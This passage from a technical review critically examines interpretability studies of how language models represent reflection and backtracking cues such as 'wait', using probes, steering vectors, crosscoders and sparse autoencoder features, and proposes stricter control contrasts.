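The examples before "wait" also don't all involve the same behaviour. In one trace from the paper, a model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and writes "Wait" when its formula divides by zero, which is a real obstacle. The reflection set includes both this case and a later one, where the model already has the right answer but writes "But wait, just to make sure" and tries another approach.

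The study compares a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is pretrained but not distilled. On 500 mathematics problems, the pretrained model reflected in about 0.6% of its responses, or three responses if it answered each problem once. The paper's example of such a response is a numbered list whose eighth step begins "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". This matches the keyword "reconsider", but such a heading is weak evidence that the model revised its reasoning.

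To get more examples, the researchers gave the pretrained model the distilled model's reasoning up to the point where the distilled model had written a reflection word. The pretrained model then produced a reflection in 18.6% of cases. They conclude that the ability is already present after pretraining but seldom shows. The increase suggests that the pretrained model can recognise places where "wait" fits, but some of it could come from the model continuing in the style of the inserted text. A control in which the inserted reasoning stopped where the distilled model had continued without reflecting would help separate these explanations.

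In both models, the activations for the two kinds of token formed separate groups when plotted with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. Such maps are useful for spotting structure, but they don't measure accuracy on new examples. The two groups overlapped in early layers, began to separate in the middle layers, and were most distinct at the end. The researchers interpret this as a representation of reflection that the model builds up in stages. A prediction of the word "wait" would also become clearer in later layers, since the last layer has to encode that prediction whenever the model assigns the word a high probability.

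The paper offers two further arguments that the direction represents reflection rather than a word. The first is that vectors from mathematics and from graduate-level science questions have a high cosine similarity, but one would expect the same of a direction that predicts the next word, because "wait" is the same word in both subjects. The second is that the vectors have a low similarity to the embedding of "wait", which represents the word as input to the model. But the activation comes from the token before "wait", so there was little reason to expect the input vector in it. The logit lens, which uses the word's row in the output matrix, would be a more relevant check, though a low score would not be conclusive either.

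The steering results are harder to explain by the word alone. The experiment amplified each activation's component along the vector and compared the effect with appending "wait" when the model tried to finish.

| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, "wait" appended | Accuracy, direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 84.1% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
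| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 44.0% | 40.1% | 57.7% |

For the two models without reasoning training, strengthening the direction produces far larger gains than those in the middle column. One might expect similar gains if it only inserted more "waits". The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers tuned the strength and layer of their intervention on a tenth of the data. The direction evidently affects how these models solve problems, but it is unclear whether it makes them revise, because the researchers measured accuracy and length and did not count reflections in the steered text.

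### The same reasoning with a different last word

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, held the preceding text fixed and changed the word that followed it. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B grade-school mathematics problems, each followed by a solution with deliberate errors and then a single word or symbol. "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Check" are cues to reflect, while "Answer", "Result" and "Output" are cues to reply at once. They intended a third group, "#", "%" and an end-of-text marker, to be neutral.

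They recorded the activation at the appended word. Each problem appears with every ending, so the question, the faulty solution and the place in the text are identical on both sides of the subtraction. This is an excellent control for $\Delta p$, which the 100-token rule leaves open. The current word, however, now differs in every example:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(h_{\text{Wait}} + h_{\text{Alternatively}} + h_{\text{Check}}\big) - \tfrac{1}{3}\big(h_{\text{Answer}} + h_{\text{Result}} + h_{\text{Output}}\big)$$

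Here $h$ is the mean activation at each word. The vector will contain the identities of these six words and anything they cause the model to compute. Using three words on each side reduces the influence of each word but does not remove the confound.

Chang and colleagues tested words they had not used to build the vector. For each candidate word in a model's vocabulary, they computed the same kind of vector and ranked the words by its cosine similarity to the original. They then appended the highest-ranked words to new problems and measured how often the model answered correctly. As a baseline, they used words whose input embeddings were closest to those of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Check".

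For Qwen, the five highest-ranked words at layer 12 were "Verify", "However", "Then", "Otherwise" and "Meanwhile". Their accuracy averaged 42.6%, compared with 27.8% for the baseline's top five, which included "Await" and "Unchecked". So the direction reflects more than similar spelling or dictionary meaning. For Gemma, the corresponding averages were 56.5% and 52.6%, a much smaller gain.

These scores measure correct answers. Qwen's accuracy was 46.2% with "Then" and 36.0% with "Wait", while Gemma's was 58.8% with "Furthermore" and 58.7% with "Wait". Neither "Then" nor "Furthermore" is a cue to reconsider, which casts doubt on whether the direction represents reflection. A simpler explanation is that it separates words that let the model keep working from words that make it answer immediately. The scoring rule could also favor longer responses, since Chang and colleagues counted a response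 as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, and a longer response contains more numbers. Testing the held-out words for reflection would require checking whether the model found and corrected the planted error.

The cosine ranking compares each candidate word's vector with a reference vector, and both have the same average activation for "Answer", "Result" and "Output" subtracted. This shared term can make almost any word look similar to the reference. For Gemma, the top five words, including "Initially", had similarities between 0.956 and 0.978, so the ranking depends on very small differences.

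Chang and colleagues also steered with vectors of this kind. They subtracted the vector above at "Wait", and accuracy fell. They added a different vector at "Answer", the average for the neutral group minus the average for "Answer", "Result" and "Output". Accuracy generally rose, though not to the level reached with explicit instructions. Across their tests, suppression lowered accuracy by more than encouragement raised it, and they suggest that suppressing reflection is easier than inducing it. But each vector is by construction the average difference between two groups of words. Subtracting the first makes the activation at "Wait" resemble the one at "Answer", and adding the second makes the activation at "Answer" resemble the one at a neutral symbol. Swapping the word inside the model would be expected to have the same effects, so these results could occur even if the vectors contained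 only the identities of the words.

### Features that raise or lower the chance of "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues started from the word and looked for the internal states that control it. Their tool, a crosscoder, is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set. These directions are called features. A crosscoder learns one set for two models together, in this case an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and the base model behind it. It receives both models' activations for the same text, $a^B$ and $a^R$, and computes

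$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W^B a^B + W^R a^R + b\big), \qquad a^R \approx \sum_j f_j v_j + b'$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $v_j$ is its direction in the reasoning model, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The base model has its own directions for the same features. A feature with a long direction in one model and a short one in the other belongs mainly to the first.

To find out how much each feature contributes to "wait", one could set it to zero and see how far the summed probability $M$ of the word's spellings falls. With 32,768 features, that would take a separate run of the model for each feature and each trace. Troitskii and colleagues used a linear approximation instead:

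$$\hat{m}_j = f_j \,\big(v_j \cdot \nabla_a M\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how quickly $M$ changes as the activation moves in each direction, and one backward pass computes it for all features. A feature with strength 2 and slope 0.05 would score 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, an estimated ten percentage points of probability. Troitskii and colleagues averaged each feature's score over 620 traces that were cut just before the first "wait", then kept the 50 features with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest.

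This method uses the next word differently from a contrastive direction. All 620 traces lead to "wait", so there is no comparison set without the word, and the score is explicitly about the word. The selected features that raise the probability of "wait" tended to respond most strongly at "wait" and "But". Those that lower it responded in more varied places, such as the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning or a final answer. More of the features that lower the probability than of those that raise it were specific to the reasoning model, though Troitskii and colleagues caution that this classification is imperfect.

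They steered with each feature at ten strengths on the problem about three primes that sum to 100. Several continuations open with "Wait" and then diverge. In one, the model writes that it will go back and try another approach. In another, it repeats that it does not know which primes it needs. In a third, it turns to something it once read, and in a fourth, it writes a question about whether there is another possibility. The same cue word can therefore introduce a restart, an expression of uncertainty, an irrelevant memory or a renewed search.

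The experiment cannot establish that the state before "wait" already determines which of these comes next, because Troitskii and colleagues kept adding the feature at every new token. The steering after "Wait" could have caused the behaviour that followed it. The interventions were also strong. At a setting of 1.25, the added vector is 1.25 times as long as the activation itself, and some of the text is barely coherent. A cleaner test would steer only the token before "wait" and then let the model continue without steering.

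Four of the features were also tested on 100 further problems, with steering applied to the first 100 tokens. The three that lower the probability of "wait" left accuracy between 79% and 84%, close to the original 81%, and made the typical response 21% to 39% longer. The fourth, which raises that probability, reduced accuracy to 61%. A language model rated how well the new text matched the intended behaviour, and average scores ranged from 31 to 83 out of 100. So the features have effects beyond one example, but they match the intended behaviours unevenly.

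### Directions fitted where no cue word comes next

Another way to keep the cue out of a direction is to record activations in text where the cue has no reason to occur. Cheng and colleagues did this for confidence. After each answer proposal, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the activation at the last token. The current word is always "is", and the next one is a digit. They split the examples at the median stated confidence and took the difference between the two halves' mean activations.

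A next-word confound remains, now in the digits, because a direction could simply separate "9" from "5". Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with a scale from 1 to 100 and with the words "low", "medium" and "high", and report that the direction was robust to the change.

They then used this direction at the end of answer proposals, where a cue word may well follow. The table shows the difference between steering one way and the other for both the confidence direction and the direction they fitted to whether the model stopped.

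| Model | Cue-word probability, confidence direction | Cue-word probability, stopping direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, stopping direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 points | 1.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 points | 0.6 points |

The two directions affect "Wait" and similar words about equally, but they are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the best layers. How strongly a direction affects the cue word is therefore weak evidence of what it represents. Stated confidence is more informative, because only one of the two directions had much effect on it.

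Cheng and colleagues also measured the confidence direction without steering. In all three models, the cue word was less probable when activations lay further towards the confident end, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.68. In Olmo and Qwen, position along the direction also correlated with stopping (0.49 and 0.64), but in the distilled model that correlation was zero. A researcher who had checked only the cue word would have concluded that the direction tracks the same decision in all three models.

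*The Value Axis* uses a task less like a reasoning trace. In 300 generated conversations, a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns after each attempt whether it succeeded. The contrast comes from the next paragraph the model writes after discovering the rule. Qwen3-8B's average activation before the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule is subtracted from its average after that point, which gives a direction. This direction separated the "before" and "after" tokens well for rules that were not used to build it. The contrast does not depend on the word "wait", but the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so position is a possible confound.

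On competition mathematics, traces with at least one backtracking phrase scored lower along this direction than traces of similar length without one, and the score dropped sharply just before the phrase. Steering towards low value increased the share of traces with such phrases. Since the direction comes from paragraphs on topics such as the weather, these results are good evidence that something more general than a word changes when the model is about to write "Wait". But backtracking is still identified by a list of thirteen phrases, so the results would look the same if many of those phrases introduced a check that changed nothing.

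### Four stricter and stricter contrasts

Because of the next-word confound, comparisons need to control for both what the model had just written and what it was about to write. The table lists four, starting with the least demanding.

| What the researcher holds equal | Example of a pair | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The current word | A full stop before "Wait" and a full stop before "So" | The prediction of the next word, the place in the trace |
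| The next word, with different behaviour | "Wait" before a revision and "Wait" before a check | How likely "Wait" was, the words after it |
| The behaviour, with a different cue | A revision that opens with "Wait" and one that opens with "That count includes one edge twice" | The opening words, the style |
| The model's probability of a cue word | Two states that each gave cue words a probability of 50%, one before a revision and one before further work | The prediction of other words and of later text |

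If a probe separates examples with the same current word, it is not just detecting that word. Judging by its maps, *From Emergence to Control* passes this test. A failure would mean that the earlier success depended on the current word or the probe used the wrong layer.

A more demanding test holds the next word fixed. The researcher collects sentences that all open with "Wait", has readers label which ones revise something, and trains a probe on the token before "Wait". In the invented example of 1,000 sentences, 220 contain a cue word, and 180 of those are backtracking. The cue detector flags all 220, so its balanced accuracy on them is 50%, while the strategy detector's is still 92.5%. Data for this test are easy to find because models often write "Wait" without revising. The timing-based labels of *Oops, Wait* would be a poor choice because rethinks and recalls differ in position by definition.

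If this probe succeeded, it would show that the state before "Wait" carries information about whether the model will backtrack or verify. A failure would be ambiguous, because the choice might be settled only after the model writes the word, and a probe a few tokens later could then detect it. But that later probe could also pick up on telling phrases such as "just to make sure".

Two sentences can begin with the same word even though the model predicted it with different confidence. Suppose the model assigns "Wait" a probability of 90% in 100 states that lead to revisions and 30% in 100 states that lead to checks. After sampling, about 90 sentences in the first group and 30 in the second will begin with "Wait". A probe that reads only the probability of "Wait" could separate these revisions from these checks perfectly, even though they all begin with the same word.

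When the behaviour is the same and the cue varies, a backtracking probe should not tell the examples apart. The researcher trains the probe on revisions that open with "Wait" and then scores revisions that open in other ways. Similar scores would show that the probe does not depend on "Wait" in particular. If the other revisions open with "Hmm" or "Actually", however, the probe might still depend on a family of related words, so the test also needs revisions without any cue. If the scores fall halfway to those of ordinary sentences, roughly half of the probe's response was to the word or to something that accompanies it. Cue-free revisions are scarce in natural traces, although the three-step rule of *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* might help to find candidates.

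The strictest contrast equalises the model's probability of producing a cue word. The researcher adds up the probabilities of all the cue words on a list, as Troitskii and colleagues did for the spellings of "wait", then pairs states with nearly the same total, where one state leads to backtracking and the other does not. A probe that succeeds on such pairs must be using something besides the total probability of the listed cues. If it fails, there is no longer evidence that it detects more than the next word, at least for that layer and position. The list has to be long because two states that both give "Wait" a 50% probability may divide the remaining probability differently, with one favouring "Alternatively" and the other "So".

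None of the studies discussed here ran any of the last three contrasts in full, and there may be no published example yet. Troitskii and colleagues came close to the second by producing different continuations after the same "Wait", but they did this by steering. Cheng and colleagues came closest to the fourth. They measured the cue-word probability and built a separate direction for it, but did not compare backtracking with other behaviour at equal probabilities. Ward and colleagues instead used positions well before the cue.

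Matching on probability may require a lot of data, because Cheng and colleagues found that cue-word probabilities cluster near zero and one, which makes intermediate states scarce. Pairs matched near one nearly all open with a cue, so they resemble the comparison with the same next word, while pairs matched near zero require revisions without a cue.

Intermediate states raise a further problem because the model samples its next word at random. If the model could either backtrack or carry on from the same text, the activation beforehand is identical for both outcomes, so no probe can tell them apart. When half of the continuations from a state backtrack, a probe on that state can predict individual continuations correctly only half the time. Labelling each state with the share of perhaps 20 sampled continuations that backtrack would avoid penalising the probe for this randomness. It would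 also allow a direct comparison, for each state, between the probability of a cue word and the rate of backtracking.

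## Inserting cue words and paraphrasing them away

Natural traces contain few revisions without a cue word, but researchers can create some by removing "Wait" from a passage and keeping the revision. They can also insert "Wait" into text that contains no revision. If a probe's score drops after the first edit and rises after the second, the probe is detecting the word rather than the revision. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used both kinds of edit to test features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature is a single direction, and its strength at a token can serve as a ready-made probe score.

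### How researchers choose "reasoning features"

An autoencoder produces tens of thousands of unlabeled features, so researchers need a rule for selecting some. According to Ma and colleagues, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) compiles a list of reasoning words and selects the features that respond selectively to them. A feature that only detects "Wait" would meet that criterion. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the features that most increase the model's next-token scores for words of this kind, so a feature that only predicts "Wait" would qualify. The selected features may still track reasoning, but being selected by these rules is not evidence that they do.

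Ma and colleagues used a third rule, also common in the field, which compares reasoning text with other text. They took 1,000 samples of each, none longer than 64 tokens, and scored a sample by the highest value the feature reached at any token in it. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{R} - \bar{a}_{NR}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

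Here $\bar{a}_R$ is the average score on reasoning text, $\bar{a}_{NR}$ is the average on other text, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the pooled within-group standard deviation. A feature that averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on other text, with a pooled standard deviation of 2.5, has a $d$ of 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The reasoning text came from two public datasets, one of traces for 1,000 hard mathematics problems (s1K-1.1) and one of written reasoning about questions on many subjects. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues tested three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer of a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They tested each layer on both datasets, for a total of 14 configurations. For the distilled model they used the autoencoder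 from Galichin and colleagues but chose its features by Cohen's $d$, so they did not test the features selected with the vocabulary rule.

They kept the top 100 features in each configuration. The average $d$ of these sets ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, so the features separate reasoning text from web text.

### Three words in a web page

For each feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens at which it was strongest on average in the reasoning data. They inserted a few of these into 500 pieces of web text and compared the feature's scores with those on 500 unaltered pieces. Four of the eight insertion methods used three single tokens, placed at the start, spread through the text, swapped in for random words, or written as a comma-separated list. The other four used pairs or triples of adjacent tokens, some of which preserved the words that usually come before the token.

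A feature's class depended on whichever of the eight insertions raised its score the most, again measured by Cohen's $d$. The table gives totals across the 14 main configurations.

| Class | Largest effect of any insertion | Features out of 1,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
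| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 364 | 26% |

Some features count twice because they were selected on both datasets. The share of features that responded at all ranged from 45% to 90%. Ma and colleagues' abstract gives that range for all 22 configurations, but it comes from the 14 main ones. The other eight covered three more models and two other ways of ranking features, and the range across all 22 is 43% to 96%. The two Gemma 2 models are at the low end, and the average effect of the best insertion in them was below 0.3.

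Chance explains little here, even though each feature is judged by the best of eight attempts. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06. A feature with no response would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching 0.2 in a given attempt, and less than a 1% chance of reaching it in any of the eight. The rule is still generous, because a feature counts as responding even if seven of the eight insertions do nothing.

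The choice of baseline is a more serious gap. Three unconnected cue words at the start of a web page make the text odd, and comparing it with unaltered pages doesn't control for that. Inserting words at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of the features in the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues report this figure. Inserting three unrelated words in the same place would have shown how much of the effect came from the cue words themselves.

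The size of the response also depends on whether one compares means or medians. For layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model on the mathematics data, mean activation was 416.5 on web text, 549.8 after the best insertion and 558.3 on reasoning text, so insertion closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so insertion closed 36% of the gap between them. A few very active features probably account for the difference.

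Inserting a cue word shows that a feature responds at least partly to the word, but not how much it responds to the behaviour. Ma and colleagues would reject a feature that responds to both, because they require a genuine reasoning feature to stay inactive on ordinary text containing reasoning phrases. That standard is reasonable for claiming that a feature represents only reasoning, but a monitor that responds to both the word and the behaviour could still be useful.

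The test can also miss the next-word confound. A language model processes text from left to right, so inserting "Wait" changes the activations only at that word and after it. A feature that predicts "Wait" is active one token earlier, where the insertion has no effect. The tokens where it is strongest may be full stops, which web pages already contain, so inserting more of them might do nothing. Some of the context-dependent features could therefore be predicting a cue word.

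### A search for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues gave the context-dependent features to a second test, taking at most 20 from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, received a feature's strongest tokens and some of the passages that activated it most. It proposed an explanation of what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample in each round:

- five texts without reasoning that fit the explanation, each of which counted as a false positive if the feature exceeded half of its highest value on the original reasoning samples;
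- five paraphrases of the activating passages that were supposed to preserve the reasoning, each of which counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest value.

The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature as genuine or not based on the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features tested in the main configurations as genuine, and rejected 236 with high confidence. It also found no genuine features in the eight additional configurations.

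Feature 14872 of the smaller Gemma 3 model is a convincing case. It responds strongly when a model works out how to share four bananas between two friends and writes "I should divide". It also responds to first-person instructions for assembling a bookshelf. When Gemini reworded the banana problem without "I" and "should", the activation disappeared even though the division remained. The feature seems to detect a narrator announcing the next step.

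Other counterexamples are weaker. One false positive begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and goes on to look up the recommended pressure. Some readers would call this planning a form of reasoning. For feature 491, an original passage plans an answer about the ethics of AI by first considering the training data. A supposed paraphrase only asserts that ethical risks are most prominent during data collection. It no longer contains a plan, so a feature that detected planning should not activate on it. The numerical rule for a false negative uses only the activation, so it doesn't test whether the paraphrase kept the plan. The model that wrote the paraphrases also made the final judgement.

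Ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind, so three successes could come from a feature that is right 94% of the time. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, however, 115 failed within two, so at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind succeeded. These rates come from a search designed to produce errors, so they don't estimate how often a feature errs on ordinary traces.

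### Why an autoencoder might keep the cue and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such results. They model an activation from reasoning text as a fixed part and a variable part:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The vector $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and $a$ is its strength, which is the same in every passage. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between passages of reasoning, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. Its coefficients are normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/(k-1)$, so the average squared length, or energy, of $g$ is 1. The variable part, $bg$, therefore has average energy $b^2$.

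An autoencoder has to describe $h$ with a few active features. In the model, it already has the right $k$ directions and chooses a coefficient $z_i$ for each one by minimising

$$\lVert h - \textstyle\sum_i z_i v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing $h$, and the second penalises the use of features, weighted by $\lambda$. Because the directions are perpendicular, each coefficient can be optimised separately. The optimum moves each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$, however many other directions there are. The variable part is spread over $k-1$ coefficients, each with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As $k$ grows, most of these fall below $\lambda/2$ and are set to zero.

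The theorem puts a limit on the energy that survives outside the cue:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{recovered energy}\big] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The quantity $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical size of a coefficient. When $\lambda/b = 0.4$, the threshold is $0.2b$. The last column uses the exact formula from the proof.

| Directions in the variable part, $k-1$ | Typical coefficient | $u$ | Upper bound on recovered energy | Exact value |
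|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.2b$ | 1 | $0.48\,b^2$ | $0.15\,b^2$ |
| 100 | $0.1b$ | 2 | $0.054\,b^2$ | $0.012\,b^2$ |
| 225 | $0.067b$ | 3 | $0.003\,b^2$ | $0.0004\,b^2$ |

If the cue is as strong as the variable part ($a = b$), the autoencoder keeps 80% of the cue's strength and 64% of its energy in every row. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

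The argument appears to blame sparsity, but a plain difference of means would do no better in this model. Suppose that activations from the comparison text average zero. Subtracting that average from the average for reasoning text gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h] - 0 = a\,v_1 + b\,\mathbb{E}[g] = a\,v_1$$

because $g$ averages zero. The contrastive direction contains only the cue, although nobody has imposed a price on using features.

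The theorem depends on the zero average, which amounts to assuming that passages of reasoning have nothing in common apart from the cue. If they also share a component $m\,v_0$, which might represent the decision to revise, the difference of means is $a\,v_1 + m\,v_0$, and the autoencoder keeps the shared component too, at strength $m - \lambda/2$, whenever $m$ exceeds the threshold of $0.2b$. A test of backtracking probes has to determine whether such a component exists, so the theorem can't count as evidence that it doesn't. Ma and colleagues rightly present their model as motivation for the experiments.

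### What this implies for backtracking

Ma and colleagues compared reasoning text with web text, and this limits what their results imply about backtracking. Their selection procedure would probably have discarded a perfect backtracking feature. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on any sample that contains backtracking and 0 on every other sample, and let $p$ be the share of reasoning samples with backtracking. For web text that contains none,

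$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}$$

The AUC is the chance that a random reasoning sample scores higher than a random web sample, with ties counting half. To qualify, a feature needed a $d$ of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6. In the traces that Ward and colleagues labelled, fewer than 2% of sentences backtracked. If 64 tokens hold about three sentences, then $p$, the share of samples with backtracking, is at most about 6%, which gives a $d$ of 0.36 and an AUC of 0.53. The feature would meet the threshold for $d$ but not the one for AUC, which would require backtracking in a fifth of all samples.

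The features that qualified respond to something widespread in reasoning text, and phrases like "First, I need to" are common there. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt a "reasoning feature" identified by contrasting reasoning text with web text. It provides much less evidence about directions found by comparing backtracking with other sentences in the same traces. The models also read traces from existing datasets instead of writing their own, so the activations may not include whatever leads a model to revise its own work.

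Nor does the failure of single features carry over to a probe. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation as a sum of features, $h \approx \sum_j f_j v_j$ plus a constant, so apart from a constant a linear probe's score is

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_j f_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

The probe can combine hundreds of features that each detect backtracking poorly on their own. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out reasoning information spread over many features, or single features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning.

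They also ran a small steering test, adding each of three top features to the larger Gemma 3 model's activations at twice that feature's highest observed strength.

| Accuracy on | No steering | With feature 1053 | With feature 0 | With feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The paper reports that accuracy either changed minimally or fell. Two of the science scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the steering damaged the output in general. The test used only one steering strength and three features, so it can't show whether these features contribute to reasoning.

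### Features for whole passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, obtained a more favourable result for backtracking by changing the autoencoder's input. Their autoencoder encodes the average of the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens, rather than one token at a time as an ordinary autoencoder does. In a 128-token chunk, a single "Wait" contributes only 1/128 of the average, while a state that lasts for 40 tokens contributes 40/128. Attention copies some trace of the word to later tokens, so the word's real share is larger, but averaging still gives more weight to states that last longer.

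Wang and colleagues trained several versions on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average of the chunk it has read, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. For comparison, they trained two token-level autoencoders on the same text. BatchTopK is a standard design, and Temporal encourages neighbouring tokens to activate similar features.

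To test them, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro write 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words for each of five relations, including backtracking, planning and induction. For each relation, they used 400 of the passages to pick one feature per autoencoder, seeking one that was active on that relation and inactive on both the other four and the Pile. The backtracking feature therefore had to distinguish backtracking from other kinds of reasoning as well as from web text, which Ma and colleagues' selection did not require. Wang and colleagues then set a detection threshold that at most 5% of a set of Pile documents exceeded.

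The other 100 passages for each relation were the native test cases, each with two rewritten partners. The cue-free partner expresses the same relation on the same broad topic, without the listed cue words or close equivalents. The cue-only partner covers the same topic and contains cue words but no backtracking. Wang and colleagues give "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" as a cue-free example and "Please wait by the entrance" as a cue-only one. A blind review removed failed rewrites before scoring.

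Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of cue-free backtracking passages, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 75%. The two token-level features each detected fewer than 5%, no more than the false-alarm rate the threshold allows on web text. Temporal had the highest detection rate on native passages, averaged over the five relations, so someone who tested only on native text would have picked it even though it depended heavily on cue words.

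Wang and colleagues combine the two controls in a generalisation score, the average of the detection rate on cue-free passages and the rejection rate on cue-only ones. A detector that always fires or never fires scores 50%. If $R$ is the detection rate on cue-free passages and $F$ is the false-alarm rate on cue-only ones, the score is $G = (R + 1 - F)/2$, so $R - F = 2G - 1$. The scores below are averaged over all five relations.

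| Autoencoder | Generalisation score, $G$ | Cue-free detections minus cue-only false alarms, $R - F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 25.9% | −48 points |
| BatchTopK | 46.6% | −7 points |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2% to 64.0% | +18 to +28 points |

Temporal's features fired far more often on cue words inserted without the reasoning than on reasoning paraphrased to remove the cue words. The Joint-Chunk features fired more often on the paraphrased reasoning, but they still made many mistakes.

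The controls favour the chunk-level autoencoders, however. DeepSeek had to avoid the words that most activated the two token-level features when it wrote the cue-free passages, and include them when it wrote the cue-only ones. Nobody removed the words that Mean-Chunk's feature might depend on. If that feature responded to a vocabulary of obstacles, such as "blocked" or "turned back", it could keep much of its score in the cue-free passages and lose it in the cue-only ones. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as a stress test built around the baselines' words. A fairer version would find the words that most activate each autoencoder's feature and make a separate set of rewrites for each.

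They averaged the token-level features over 128-token chunks to check whether the baselines did poorly only because they were read one token at a time. For BatchTopK on backtracking, detection on native passages fell by 31 percentage points and rejection of cue-only passages rose by 24. So averaging afterwards made the feature less sensitive to stray words but also made it miss more real cases.

The passages are all prose paragraphs about events and decisions, written by one language model from a template. A feature that detects a changed plan in such a paragraph might not respond when a model corrects its own arithmetic. The score covers a whole document, so it can't show where the revision occurs. Still, a score of 66% on text without the usual cues is direct evidence that a single feature can respond to more than those words. Ma and colleagues found no such feature among those they tested.

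### A paraphrase test for one passage

In one example, a model has to count the sides in a drawing of two hexagons that share a side. It adds six and six, then corrects the total to 11 because it counted the shared side twice. The table gives five versions of this passage, with invented probe scores, that cover the four combinations of cue and backtracking. Each score is the value of $w \cdot h + b$ before it is converted to a probability, so a score above zero counts as a detection.

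| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The drawing has 6 + 6 = 12 sides. Wait, I counted the shared side twice. It has 11." | 2.9 |
| Reworded, cue kept | "The drawing has 6 + 6 = 12 sides. Wait, the common side is in there two times. It has 11." | 2.3 |
| Reworded, cue removed | "The drawing has 6 + 6 = 12 sides. That count includes the shared side twice. It has 11." | 0.9 |
| Cue without a revision | "The drawing has 6 + 5 = 11 sides. Wait, let me count the shared side again. It has 11." | 1.6 |
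| Neither | "The drawing has 6 + 5 = 11 sides. That count includes the shared side once. It has 11." | −0.5 |

The researcher reads the probe at the final full stop. Every version ends with "It has 11.", so the probed token and the words just before it are always the same.

The version without a cue scores 2.0 lower than the original, but 0.6 of that drop comes from rewording, because the reworded version that keeps "Wait" also scores 0.6 lower. A fairer measure of the cue's effect is the difference between the two reworded versions, which is 1.4. In the passages without a revision, the cue adds 2.1. The revision itself adds 0.7 when a cue is present (2.3 against 1.6) and 1.4 when it is absent (0.9 against −0.5). On average, the cue raises this invented probe's score by 1.75 and the behaviour raises it by 1.05.

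A real test would need perhaps a hundred such passages, because in any single passage a word like "includes" could have its own effect.

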